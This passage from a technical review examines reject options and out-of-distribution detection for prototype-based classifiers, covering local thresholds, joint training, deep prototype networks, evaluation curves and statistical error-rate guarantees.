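Fischer and colleagues conclude that local thresholds help mainly with simple models, and that the benefit is smaller for flexible ones such as LGMLVQ. The pearl necklace data support their explanation that a flexible model already puts its scores on a common scale. But the smaller benefit may also be partly due to setting the thresholds on the same data they had used to train the classifier, where a flexible model makes few errors. In a cell without errors, raising the threshold would only add false rejects,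 so the optimisation leaves it at its lowest value. Fischer reports that this happened with LGMLVQ on Coil and with the support vector machine on Coil and Tecator, where there were too few training errors, or none, to set useful thresholds. Some of these classifiers still made errors on new data, and better-placed thresholds might have caught them.

A designer can avoid this by setting the thresholds on labelled inputs that the classifier did not train on, which is also a condition for most guarantees on new data. But the designer then has to divide these held-out inputs among the cells. If a cell contains 20 of them and the classifier gets one wrong, the cell's threshold depends entirely on that one input's score. As a practical compromise, the designer can start with one threshold for all cells and look at the inputs whose scores lie near it. If the classifier gets about the same share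 of these wrong in every cell, separate thresholds would help little. If the shares differ widely and each cell contains enough errors to estimate them, the designer should set a separate threshold for each cell.

Fischer and colleagues trained GMLVQ on 90% of the 147 patients in the tumour data and tested it on the rest, repeating this for 1,000 random splits. Each test set contained about 15 patients, so a 10% rejection rate means rejecting one or two of them. Averaging over the splits makes the curve smooth, but the splits all reuse the same 147 patients, so the advantage of local thresholds at higher rejection rates might not appear in another group.

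The comparison with the support vector machine on these data is also slightly uneven. About 1% of the steroid values (56 of 4,704) are missing. GMLVQ leaves them out of the distance, both in training and when it computes RelSim. The support vector machine needs complete data, so Fischer and colleagues filled each gap with the average of the patient's class. For a test patient, that would reveal something about the diagnosis to be predicted. The effect is probably small because so few values are missing, and if anything it favoured the support vector machine. GMLVQ matched the support vector machine's performance using 2 prototypes, compared with an average of 31 stored patients.

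The idea also works for other classifiers that divide the space into regions. Fischer applied it to decision trees, which split the inputs by yes-or-no tests on single measurements. She gave each final region of the tree its own threshold on the distance to the nearest class border. These thresholds improved the trees considerably on the two overlapping clusters and slightly on the pearl necklace. Separate thresholds for each class did not improve the support vector machine on either data set.

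For safety, the choice between a simple model with local thresholds and a flexible model with a single threshold depends on more than these curves. GMLVQ keeps its protection against distant inputs as long as every local threshold is above 0, whereas LGMLVQ can lose it. The cross-validation would not have shown this, because these test sets probably contained few unfamiliar inputs.

### Learning the threshold during training

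In all these experiments, the thresholds came after training, so the prototypes never took account of them. The alternative is to include the cost of rejections in the function that training minimises. Fischer and Villmann do this for a model that, like RSLVQ, centres a bell curve on each prototype. The model accepts an input x if its highest class probability is at least 1 − θ, so here a larger θ means fewer rejections. A training input with the true class y adds to the total cost

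- Ce · Σ p(z) · p(x | z), summed over all classes z other than y, if the model accepts it,
- Cr · p(x) if the model rejects it.

Here p(z) is the share of class z in the data, p(x | z) is the density of that class at x, and p(x) is the total density. Ce and Cr are the costs of an error and a rejection.

Gradient descent needs a loss that changes smoothly, but this one jumps when an input crosses the threshold. Fischer and Villmann therefore replace the jump with a steep S-shaped function and the highest class probability with a smooth approximation. They can then update the prototypes and θ together after each training input. Only inputs near the threshold have much influence on θ. Such an input makes the threshold stricter if accepting it gives a higher loss than rejecting it, and more lenient otherwise.

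The published cost function has two problems to fix before use. First, both costs are proportional to densities, which approach zero far from the prototypes. If all prototypes moved far from the data, the total cost would also approach zero, even though the model would be useless. For the same reason, minimizing the cost of a rejected input pushes every prototype away from it, including those of the correct class. Dividing both costs by p(x) would solve this, because a rejection would then always cost Cr.

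The other problem is that the loss for accepting an input depends on the probability the model gives to the wrong classes, even when the label is right. Suppose there are two classes and the model correctly gives one of them a probability of 0.95. The label is then wrong 5% of the time, so the expected loss should be 0.05. But the formula gives a loss of 0.05 in the 95% of cases where the label is right and 0.95 in the other 5%, which averages to 0.095. Using this formula to train a threshold on the predicted label's probability would make the threshold too strict. At b = 0.05, Chow's rule accepts labels with a probability of at least 0.95, whereas the trained threshold would settle at about 0.974.

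Other versions apply the threshold directly to distances. In *Learning Vector Quantization with Adaptive Cost-Based Outlier-Rejection*, Villmann, Kaden and colleagues (2015) use training to adjust the distance threshold for rejecting unfamiliar inputs, based on rejection costs that the designer sets beforehand. Training aims for few errors, low rejection costs and prototypes that represent the data faithfully. Faithful prototypes are important for distance-based rejection because ordinary LVQ training can leave a prototype to one side of its class.

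Joint training has much weaker experimental support than setting thresholds after training. Fischer and Villmann had not yet tested their own model. They describe an earlier LVQ model with a self-adjusting threshold, Reject-LVQ, as robust and good in performance, but they give no figures and don't compare it with a threshold added after training. The case for joint training therefore rests mainly on the argument that effort spent on inputs the classifier will reject is wasted.

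For example, suppose 1,000 inputs are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 10. Those below 4 belong to class A and those above 6 belong to class B. Between 4 and 6 the classes are mixed, with 60% of the inputs from A. Without rejection, the best border is at 6, which leaves 80 errors. If b is 0.2, the classifier should reject the 200 mixed inputs. But a common threshold on Dist, the distance to the border, rejects equally far on both sides, so it has to reject everything from 4 to 8 to cover them. Those 400 rejections count as much as the 80 errors they prevent.

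Joint training could move the border to 5, where a threshold of 1 rejects only the mixed inputs, those between 4 and 6, and cuts the loss from 80 to 40. In this case, local thresholds are a much simpler way to get the same result. They leave the border where it is and use a threshold of 2 in A's cell and 0 in B's.

Joint training can do more when the prototypes are in the wrong place. Suppose class A consists of two separate groups, one of them thoroughly mixed with another class, and the model has only one prototype for A. Ordinary training may put the prototype between the groups, and the classifier then mislabels some inputs from the clean group as well. Thresholds can withhold those labels but can't correct them. With a low rejection cost, joint training could move the prototype to the clean group and reject inputs from the mixed one. Adding a second prototype for A might achieve the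 same and is easier to try.

Joint training also makes it harder to change the costs later, because each new set of costs requires a new model. With a separate threshold, a hospital whose second test becomes cheaper can keep its classifier and choose another point on the accuracy-reject curve. Joint training may also make the labels that the model would give to rejected inputs less accurate, which matters if an operator sometimes overrides a rejection and asks for the most likely class. It is therefore most worth trying when the costs are known and stable, the model has to stay very small, and local thresholds set on held-out data still leave too many errors or reject too many correct labels.

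## Prototypes inside deep networks

Classifiers for photographs usually measure distances between features, the numbers a neural network computes from an image, rather than between pixels. The prototypes are points in the same feature space. Training adjusts the network along with the prototypes, so it also determines which images are close together. Scores such as RelSim and Conf work as before, but a short distance to a prototype no longer shows that an input resembles the training data.

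Suppose each input in the two-prototype example has a second measurement, which was near 0 in all the training data. The network's only feature is the first measurement. An input at (0, 1,000) then has a feature value of 0 and lies on A's prototype. Its d+ is 0 and its RelSim is 1, so no threshold on either score can reject it. GMLVQ has the same weakness, but a deep network can discard far more of the input.

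Many networks also rescale each feature list z to length 1, which puts all inputs on a sphere. The squared distance to a prototype p of length 1 is then 2 − 2pᵀz and can't exceed 4. Even a very strange input lies somewhere on this sphere, possibly next to a prototype.

Researchers usually test remedies by training on one image collection and treating another as unfamiliar. They call the unfamiliar collection "near" if it resembles the training images in content or style, and "far" otherwise. AUROC is the probability that a random familiar input gets a higher certainty score than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50%. The false-positive rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the classifier accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

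### Rebuilding the input from its features

An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into features, and a decoder, which is trained to rebuild the image from them. If the features omit something unusual, the rebuilt image will lack it. In the example, the decoder receives only the feature 0 and returns a typical member of class A, whose second measurement is near 0 instead of 1,000.

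Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues (2025), in *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, combine this check with prototypes. Their model, ProtoDistVAE, encodes each image as a small bell curve in feature space. Training minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

- the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, where each class has a weight of exp(−(d/α)^β) and d is the plain distance to its nearest prototype,
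- the mismatch between the image's bell curve and one of width 1 around the nearest correct prototype,
- the difference between the image and its reconstruction, as measured by a network calibrated to human perception,
- a term that keeps the prototypes of a class apart.

They set α = β = 2, which makes the class probabilities those of RSLVQ with σ = √2. They also used one prototype per class, because more did not help. With one prototype per class, the fourth term is constant and has no effect.

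The exponent matters because tighter classes make good reconstruction harder. If training pulls all images of a class onto one point, the decoder has no information to distinguish them. An earlier model, ProtoVAE, pulled hardest close to the prototype. In ProtoDistVAE, the slope of (d/2)² is d/2, which falls to zero at the prototype, so images can stay spread out within a limited region.

The rejection score combines the reconstruction error with the ratio of d+ to the sum of the distances to all prototypes. With two classes, this ratio is (1 − RelSim)/2 for plain distances. The program rescales both values on validation data and takes the larger, so failing either test is enough for rejection, as in Comb.

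The table compares its AUROC with that of a nearest-neighbour score, which uses the distance to stored training images in an ordinary network's features.

| Training images | ProtoDistVAE, near / far | Nearest neighbours, near / far |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.9% / 100.0% | 96.5% / 96.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 80.0% / 90.6% | 90.5% / 92.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (the same, 100 classes) | 65.3% / 74.2% | 79.9% / 82.2% |
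| ImageNet (larger, more varied photographs) | 69.6% / 80.1% | 80.8% / 98.0% |

According to the abstract, the method outperforms earlier ones, but in this comparison it does so only on the digits. It also labelled only 48.8% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 77.1% for the network used to compute the nearest-neighbour score. Orglmeister and colleagues suggest that classifying images and modelling their distribution in the same feature space interfere with each other when there are many classes.

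The method did better in a railway test. The network learned to distinguish people from trains in images from a camera on a commuter train, and the unfamiliar inputs were 5,001 images in which an object detector had wrongly reported an object. The AUROC was 87.9% with the distance ratio and 88.8% with Conf instead, and the network labelled 99.5% of the people and trains correctly. The method and PixMix, a form of training with altered images, did best. Orglmeister and colleagues attribute the result to uniform data, with similar camera angles and little variation in weather or lighting. Because of that uniformity, the test doesn't show how the method would handle ordinary images after a change of season or camera.

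### Several prototypes for a varied class

An apple looks much the same in most photographs, while lions appear alone, in groups and from many angles. Pulling all the lion images towards one prototype encourages the network to discard their differences. PALM, a method from 2024, therefore gives every class six prototypes. Two methods from one research group instead vary the number by class.

Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?*, change the number during training. Their method, PID, puts the features on a sphere and computes class probabilities as

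p(c | z) = Σ wₖ exp(pₖᵀz / τ) / (the same sum over the prototypes of all classes)

where the sum in the numerator runs over the prototypes of class c and the weights wₖ assign the input mainly to a few of them. On a sphere, this is again the RSLVQ formula, with σ² = τ and weights that depend on the input. The training loss has one part that raises the probability of the true class and another that draws prototypes of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart.

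After the features have stabilised, PID splits a prototype in two if its inputs vary more than twice as much as the average for the class's prototypes. (A class needs at least three prototypes for this, since one of two variances can't exceed twice their average.) Later it removes prototypes for which

(distance to the nearest prototype of another class) / (distance to the nearest one of the same class)

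is below 2.5. On CIFAR-100, the total rose to 726 and then fell to 168.

*Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents APEX, which chooses the number of prototypes for each class before training. It extracts features with DINOv2, a large pretrained network, and fits a mixture of bell curves to each class, adding a curve only if it improves the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. When every class had six prototypes, as in PALM, about 9% of them nearly coincided with one from another class, such as leopard with tiger or rose with tulip, but none did with the adapted numbers.

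Both methods use the prototypes mainly to shape the features. To reject inputs, they use the Mahalanobis distance, which has the same form as GMLVQ's distance but bases Λ on the spread of the data instead of on class separation. APEX measures this Mahalanobis distance from each class average and shortens it for classes whose prototypes are compact and well separated.

The table gives results for networks trained on CIFAR-100. The baseline is the highest class probability of an ordinary network.

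| Method | False-positive rate, far / near | AUROC, far / near |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 83.6% / 87.2% | 74.6% / 72.3% |
| PALM | 33.4% / 66.5% | 92.5% / 79.8% |
| PID | 25.3% / 63.6% | 93.9% / 80.0% |
| APEX | 29.3% / 63.3% | 92.9% / 81.0% |

Shaping the features clearly helps with far inputs on average, but the results vary widely between datasets. Among the far sets, PID accepted 2% of house-number images and 66% of Places365 scenes. Among the near sets, it accepted 19% of one set of resized ImageNet pictures and 69% of another set prepared differently, so the lower figure may reflect traces of resizing more than image content. PID accepted 90% of unfamiliar images from CIFAR-10, and its AUROC there was 67.7%, compared with 76.3% for the plain class probability.

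PID's lead over PALM also depends on the exact splitting factor. Changing the factor from 2.0 to 1.9 or 2.1 raised PID's far false-positive rate from 25.3% to 36.7% or 38.6%, and none of the five other values tried did better than PALM. Peng and colleagues report this search on the same test average as the main result. A designer who can't tune the factor on the unfamiliar inputs that will occur in use shouldn't expect a rate of 25.3%.

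The most informative check of APEX was to shuffle the numbers of prototypes among the classes. Before the distance adjustment, the far false-positive rate was 30.8% with shuffled numbers and 30.1% with the correct ones. This difference is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.3 points, although Peng and colleagues conclude that matching the number to the class is essential. Most of the improvement over PALM came from giving classes different numbers of prototypes, even when those numbers were assigned to the wrong classes.

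### When attraction spoils the ranking

These losses are meant to keep familiar inputs close to their prototypes. But if a change pulls unfamiliar inputs in even more, detection gets worse. Suppose a familiar input has a certainty score of 0.6 and an unfamiliar one has 0.5. If attraction raises them to 0.7 and 0.8, both inputs fit a class better, but the unfamiliar one now scores higher than the familiar one.

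Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that, apart from ties,

change in AUROC = P(corrected pairs) − P(spoiled pairs)

where each pair consists of a familiar and an unfamiliar input. For a small change, only pairs with nearly equal scores can switch order. The average change over all pairs can therefore point in the wrong direction. They also prove that no fixed adjustment that reverses the order of some inputs can improve AUROC for every possible mix of familiar and unfamiliar data.

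The experiments left a trained network unchanged and moved each new input's features towards stored training features, called anchors. The score was the best fit to any class at any step, so adding steps could never lower it. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet, the best number of steps raised AUROC by 0.1 to 0.8 points. On the full ImageNet, even the best number of steps, chosen afterwards, lowered AUROC by 1.6 points for near inputs and 3.1 points for far ones.

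One possible explanation was that other classes pulled the features away from the best-fitting class. Wang and Xiao therefore tested a rule that follows only the class that currently fits best. The rule raised AUROC by 1.1 points on held-out ImageNet data but, with the same settings, lowered it by 0.4 to 1.4 points on the other three collections. None of the 20,205 paths they checked switched to another class, so switching can't explain the loss.

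These experiments move features after training, so they don't show that the losses in PID or APEX are harmful. But the argument about pairs applies to any change in a score, so a designer can't assume that tighter classes improve rejection and has to check the order on both kinds of input.

Their tests of fixed scores also complicate the case for several prototypes and separate limits. On ImageNet validation data, five anchors per class with a separate width for each class gave an AUROC of 73.2%. Sharing one width across classes raised it to 87.1%, and replacing the anchors with their average raised it to 90.2%. The separate widths were probably unreliable because each came from only a few images.

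### Looking for known parts

A part-prototype network compares patches of an image with prototypes for parts, such as a beak or a wheel. In ProtoPNet, an early example, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the others, as *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) describes. A class's score can therefore rise only because the parts of other classes are missing.

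PIP-Net, introduced in 2023, has no negative weights. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) likens it to a scoring sheet:

score of class c = Σ w(c, k) · s(k), with w(c, k) ≥ 0

where s(k) is the strongest match of prototype k anywhere in the image. If no relevant part appears, every class scores close to 0, and the classifier can withhold the label by applying a threshold to the highest score. Suppose "bird" has a weight of 2 for beaks and 1.5 for wings. Matches of 0.9 and 0.8 give a score of 3.0, while matches of 0.05 and 0.02 give 0.13. A threshold of 1 accepts the first image and rejects the second, and the user can see that the network found neither part.

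According to *Birds look like cars* (2025), training combines a classification loss with two terms for the prototypes. It starts with contrastive pretraining, which teaches the network to give similar features to different versions of the same image. This lets the network form prototypes before it learns which classes they support.

PIP-Net can give an unfamiliar image a high score because it rescales the matches at each patch to sum to 1 over all prototypes. According to *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), this "forces each patch to belong to exactly one prototype." An unfamiliar patch does no harm if it matches a prototype without weight for any class, or if it matches hundreds of prototypes weakly. But the tip of a pair of pliers may slightly resemble a beak and resemble every other prototype even less. Rescaling can then turn that slight resemblance into a match of 0.9, and the image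 scores 1.8 as a bird. Conf fails far from the data for the same reason. PIP-Net can reject an image when all its class scores are near zero, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that unfamiliar images get low scores.

The explanation also depends on people being able to recognise the prototypes. *Personalized Interpretability* notes that users often find PIP-Net's parts unclear, and "no known part" is of little use to them if they can't say what the known parts are.

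### "None of these" or a distance limit

Another option is to add a "none of these" class. In a prototype classifier, this can be equivalent to a distance limit. Suppose each class in the two-prototype example has a weight of exp(−d/2σ²), where d is the squared distance to its prototype, and "none" has a constant weight of 0.01. With σ = 6, "none" has the highest weight whenever d+ exceeds 332, or when the input is more than 18.2 from the nearest prototype. A "none" class differs from a distance limit when training sets the weights from examples that fit no class.

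*ZeroPoint* (Marín, 2026) tests such training on text. The model reads a message and a list of options, such as the queues for a support ticket, and chooses one or none. An ordinary softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that sum to 1, can't learn when to choose none, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. ZeroPoint therefore measures each option's fit, *a*, from a fixed zero. An option's weight is exp(*a*/*T*) − 1, so an option with no fit gets zero probability. The weight of "none" is a constant, exp(*b*). With the trained values of *T* and *b*, the model chooses an option only if that option's fit exceeds about 1.17.

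To isolate the effect of the fixed zero, Marín kept the text encoder unchanged and trained only the output layer, testing several versions of it. The table shows averages over eight tests with 7,537 cases. A decision is correct if it picks the right option, or "none" when no option is right.

| Output layer | Correct decisions | AUROC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed zero | 69.7% | 86.1% | 48.3% |
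| Learned "none" class | 69.6% | 85.9% | 50.3% |
| Softmax with a threshold | 61.3% | 71.1% | 84.9% |

The fixed zero had almost no advantage over a learned "none" class, which made fewer confident mistakes. Both did much better than the softmax, which had trained without examples where no option fits. Marín also concludes that these examples account for most of the benefit. They were easy to make by removing the right option from a list. A classifier with fixed classes needs real examples of "none", such as the false detections in the railway data, and may still fail on kinds of input that the examples leave out.

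Marín also compared the fixed zero with a Mahalanobis distance in an early version of the model. The last column of the table gives the released model's AUROC on similar tests.

| Inputs without a right answer | Fixed zero, early version | Distance, early version | Fixed zero, released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets whose queue is missing from the list | 73.0% | 48.8% | 50.8% |
| Film reviews and newsgroup posts | 61.2% | 100.0% | 99.3% |

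What a "none" answer detects depends heavily on the features and the training examples. The early results suggest that "none" detects missing answers and distance detects foreign texts, but the released model shows the opposite pattern. Fine-tuning all of that model's layers on 100 to 1,000 labelled tickets raised the 50.8% to between 65% and 71%. The distance score's result on the tickets is expected, because removing a queue from the list doesn't change the ticket's text. Images of a class missing from an image classifier might well look different and be easier to detect by distance.

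For a prototype classifier, the evidence favours keeping a distance limit for inputs unrelated to the task and adding a "none" class where the designer can collect realistic examples. There is little reason to prefer a fixed zero to a learned class.

### Paying for a second measurement

A rejection can also trigger another measurement. Bahng, Donnelly and colleagues (2025, *What You See is (Usually) What You Get*) classify insects from photographs and request genetic data only when the result could change the label. Genetic data are far more informative than photographs, but obtaining them costs money and often means capturing or killing the insect. They tested the method on 516 species from the BIOSCAN-1M collection.

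The system has one part-prototype network for images and one for genetic sequences, and it averages their class scores with learned weights. For a new photograph, it

- predicts from the image what the genetic scores would be,
- takes an error margin for each prediction from held-out insects,
- lowers the genetic score of the leading species by its margin and raises all the others by theirs,
- requests the genetic test if the leading species no longer wins.

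Suppose both networks have equal weight, the image scores of two species are 8 and 3, and the predicted genetic scores are 6 and 2. With margins of 2 on the genetic scores, the worst-case averages are 6 for the first species and 3.5 for the second, so the system skips the genetic test. With margins of 5, they are 4.5 and 5, so the second species could score higher and the system requests the test.

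With margins set at 95% confidence, the system labelled 40.3% of the insects from the photograph alone. Its balanced accuracy, which counts each species equally, was 97.3%, compared with 79.1% for the image network alone and 98.2% for the genetic network alone. If the insects labelled from photographs had been chosen at random, balanced accuracy would have been about 90.5%, so the rule picks out the easy cases. Compared with testing every insect, the system saves about 48 genetic tests for each additional error, so skipping tests is worthwhile if avoiding one error is worth less than about 48 tests.

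Part of the saving comes from two additional loss terms used in training, which reward a clear lead for the highest-scoring species and a larger weight for the image. Without them, the system labelled only 10.4% of the insects from the photograph alone, with nearly the same accuracy.

The margins concern whether the genetic data would change the system's answer, not whether that answer is right. Each margin covers only one species' score, so the 95% confidence level doesn't automatically apply to all 516 together. Bahng and colleagues found that the system wrongly skipped the test less often than the nominal rate at almost every confidence level. But the margins come from insects of known species. If an unknown species looks enough like a known one in a photograph, the system will skip the genetic test that might have revealed the difference.

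## Testing a classifier that can reject

The error margins in the insect experiment came from insects that the networks had not trained on. A test of a reject option needs two separate sets of such held-out data, one to set the threshold and one to measure the result. A rule with a true error rate of 1% has a 37% chance of making no errors on 100 accepted inputs, so a designer who tries several thresholds or scores on the same 100 inputs can easily find one that makes no errors by chance.

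*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) divides the data further. It uses 45,000 of the 60,000 photographs in CIFAR-10 to train the network, 2,000 to choose which training epoch to keep, 1,000 to compute class averages, 1,000 to fit combined scores and fix the candidate thresholds, 1,000 to set the thresholds, and 10,000 to test the result. A prototype classifier with RelSim needs only three sets, one each for training, setting thresholds and testing. All measurements from one patient, or all photographs of one object, belong in the same set.

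An accuracy-reject curve drawn from test data shows trade-offs that a designer could find only by knowing the test labels. To test the classifier as it will run, the designer fixes the rejection threshold first, then reports the classifier's accuracy on the test data and the share of inputs it accepts.

### When one class is rare

Suppose a classifier examines 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a malignant tumour. The table shows the results without rejection and at two rejection thresholds.

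| Threshold | Accepted patients | Malignant, found | Malignant, labelled benign | Malignant, rejected | Benign, labelled malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Low | 900 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 10 |
| High | 800 | 2 | 3 | 45 | 1 |

Accuracy on the accepted patients rises from 96.0% to 98.3% and then 99.5%, while the number of tumours found falls from 40 to 2. At the high threshold, a program that called every accepted patient benign would be almost as accurate, at 99.4%.

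Whether the high threshold is dangerous depends on what happens after a rejection. The threshold reduces the number of tumours labelled benign from 10 to 3, and the 45 rejected patients with tumours are better off if they get a reliable second test. If nothing follows a rejection, 48 of the 50 tumours go unrecognised. The classifier's accuracy is the same whether or not rejected patients get a second test.

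Fischer and Wollstadt propose two further curves for such data. Among accepted inputs, the precision-reject curve plots the share of "malignant" labels that are right, and the recall-reject curve plots the share of malignant cases that get the right label.

| Threshold | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Found, of all 50 tumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 57% | 80% | 80% |
| Low | 98.3% | 67% | 80% | 40% |
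| High | 99.5% | 67% | 40% | 4% |

Recall shows the problem only at the high threshold. At the low threshold, recall is still 80% even though the classifier has rejected half of the malignant cases, because a rejected tumour doesn't count as a miss. A designer should therefore also plot the share of each class that the classifier rejects.

On the artificial Gaussian clusters, which have equally large classes, the new curves added little. Like the accuracy-reject curves, they stayed close to the best possible ones at least until the classifier rejected about 20% of inputs. On the adrenal tumour data, with 102 benign and 45 malignant cases, precision stayed close to accuracy as long as the classifier accepted at least 80% of patients, but recall changed differently. At higher thresholds, precision and recall both fell while accuracy rose. Results on the Tecator and Haberman data were similar,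 though precision diverged from accuracy only when the classifier rejected most inputs.

Fischer and Wollstadt plot these results as curves without giving the numbers, and their text doesn't say which class the precision and recall are for. On the Haberman dataset, recall without rejection was higher than accuracy. Accuracy is the average of the two classes' recalls, weighted by class size, so they must have used the class that the models recognised better, which is probably the larger one. For a safety test, the designer should plot the curves for the dangerous class.

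### Condensing a curve to one number

Researchers often compare reject options by the area under a curve. The most common version, AURC, is the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over every share of inputs the classifier could accept, so a lower value is better. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that AURC can favour the worse system, and that the area under an accuracy-reject curve has the same fault.

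Suppose two classifiers each rank 10 inputs by certainty score, from highest to lowest. Each classifier's AUROC here is the probability that an input it labelled correctly scores higher than one it labelled wrongly.

| | Errors at ranks | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 1 and 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Classifier 2 | 4, 5 and 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

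Classifier 1 makes fewer errors and ranks them better, yet classifier 2 has the better AURC. This is because classifier 1 makes an error at rank 1, so its error rate is 100% when it accepts one input and 50% when it accepts two. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives the weight of an error as −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of inputs with a lower score. The weight is 0.69 for an error in the middle of the ranking and 4.6 for one at the 99th percentile, and it has no upper limit.

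Traub and colleagues propose AUGRC, which divides the accepted errors by the number of all inputs instead of the accepted ones. An error's weight then grows only in proportion to its confidence rank. They compared 13 certainty scores on six data sets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of them. On CIFAR-10, a method with lower accuracy and a worse confidence ranking got a better AURC than another method, because the other method had a few errors among its most confident labels. The photographs it misclassified with such confidence were ambiguous or mislabeled in the data set, so AURC may partly measure mistakes in the test data.

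Confident errors matter for safety because no practical threshold removes them, but a designer can inspect them individually. Both areas also average over thresholds that nobody would use, such as one that accepts 5% of inputs. Someone who has to meet a limit on the error rate learns more from the share of inputs accepted at that limit. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules from mass spectra, reports both this share and the area, and checks the error rate on held-out data.

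### How many cases a safety claim needs

A test without errors doesn't prove an error rate of zero. If the true error rate among accepted inputs is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent accepted cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on the error rate, which is about 3/n. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% at this confidence level therefore takes about 3,000 accepted cases without an error.

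If the test contains k errors, the upper limit b at confidence 1 − δ is the solution of

Σ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j from 0 to k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. The left side is the chance of seeing at most k errors if the true rate is b.

| Errors in the test | Accepted cases needed to claim less than 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
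| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

A good classifier can easily fail the smallest test, which requires 3,000 cases without an error. If its true error rate is 0.05%, half the claimed limit, it has only a 22% chance of passing. A designer who expects a few errors should plan a larger test from the start. Correcting the classifier after an error and repeating the test on the same cases doesn't count, because those cases have influenced the design.

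Rejected inputs don't count towards the 3,000 either, so testing a classifier that accepts half of its inputs takes 6,000 inputs. A rare class requires many more. At the high threshold in the tumour example, only 5 of 1,000 patients are both malignant and accepted. To show that the classifier calls fewer than 0.1% of such patients benign, a hospital would have to examine about 600,000 patients.

The cases must also be independent. A camera that takes 30 frames per second records 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, but they may all show the same stretch of road. The adrenal tumour data contain 147 independent patients. Even if a fixed classifier labelled all 147 correctly in an independent test, the upper limit on its error rate would be 2% overall and 6.4% for the 45 malignant cases.

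### Thresholds with a guarantee

The upper limit above applies to a threshold that the designer fixed before looking at the test labels. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, extend it to a threshold chosen from the same labelled data. The user sets a target error rate and the acceptable chance δ that the guarantee fails. The program then

- sorts m labelled calibration inputs by certainty score and tries the threshold in the middle,
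- computes the upper limit on the error rate among the accepted inputs,
- lowers the threshold if the limit is below the target, and raises it otherwise,
- repeats this about log₂ m times, halving the remaining range each time.

Each step uses δ divided by the number of steps, so the chance that any of the limits is wrong stays below δ. With 5,000 calibration inputs there are 13 steps.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the true error rate among accepted inputs does not exceed the limit computed for the final threshold. This guarantee holds for any score, including RelSim, but a poor score leads to a low accepted share or to a limit above the target, so the designer has to check the final limit as well as the target. The guarantee covers the error rate over all accepted inputs together, and the rate within one class or Voronoi cell can be much higher.

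Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method with a deep network's highest class probability as the score and δ = 0.001. With a target error rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, the classifier accepted 78.6% of the test images and mislabelled 0.92% of those. With a target of 2% on CIFAR-100, it accepted only 21%. The observed error rates stayed below the reported limits.

But those limits don't match the stated confidence. In the first CIFAR-10 example, the classifier accepted about 3,911 calibration images and mislabelled about 31. The published upper limit is 0.99%, but at δ = 0.001 the formula gives about 1.3%, or 1.5% with the correction for 13 steps. This doesn't affect the theorem, but the accepted shares in the experiment are higher than a 99.9% guarantee would allow.

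Gogulapati applies the same kind of limit to 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size, all fixed in advance. For all 315 limits to hold together with 95% confidence, each has to hold with 99.98% confidence. This raises the number of error-free cases needed for a 5% limit from 59 to 171. With 1,000 calibration images and a score based on the spread of the class probabilities, the classifier accepted 84.8% of the test images, with an observed error rate of 2.05%. That rate is below the 5% target mostly because the limit has to hold with such high confidence.

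With 250 calibration images, no threshold on the distance to the predicted class's average could meet the 5% target. This score is essentially −d+ with one prototype per class. It ranked errors worse than the class probabilities did, with an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.92. The result agrees with Fischer's finding that −d+ alone misses borderline errors, but it comes from one network and one data set, and Gogulapati didn't test RelSim.

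#### Guarantees that hold on average

Newer methods use the calibration data more efficiently but give weaker guarantees. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) addresses a problem that arises when a designer picks the lowest threshold with an acceptable error rate on the calibration data. A stricter threshold can raise the error rate among accepted inputs. If 2 of 50 accepted inputs are errors, the rate is 4%, and if a stricter threshold then rejects 10 correctly labelled inputs, the rate rises to 5%. Conformal risk control, an established method, assumes that this can't happen, and its guarantee can fail badly when it does.

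Angelopoulos adds a term for how much the threshold depends on any single calibration case. If the calibration target is α, the average error rate among accepted inputs is at most

α + 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / ((n + 1) · c)

where n is the number of calibration cases and c is the accepted share. K is the largest number of places that the threshold moves in the sorted list when one case drops out, and E[K] is its average. (The published bound omits c, but the loss behind it counts errors among all inputs, so a statement about accepted ones requires the division.) With α = 5%, n = 1,000, E[K] = 5 and c = 0.8, the bound is 6.2%. The designer has to estimate E[K] by resampling the data, which makes the bound itself an estimate.

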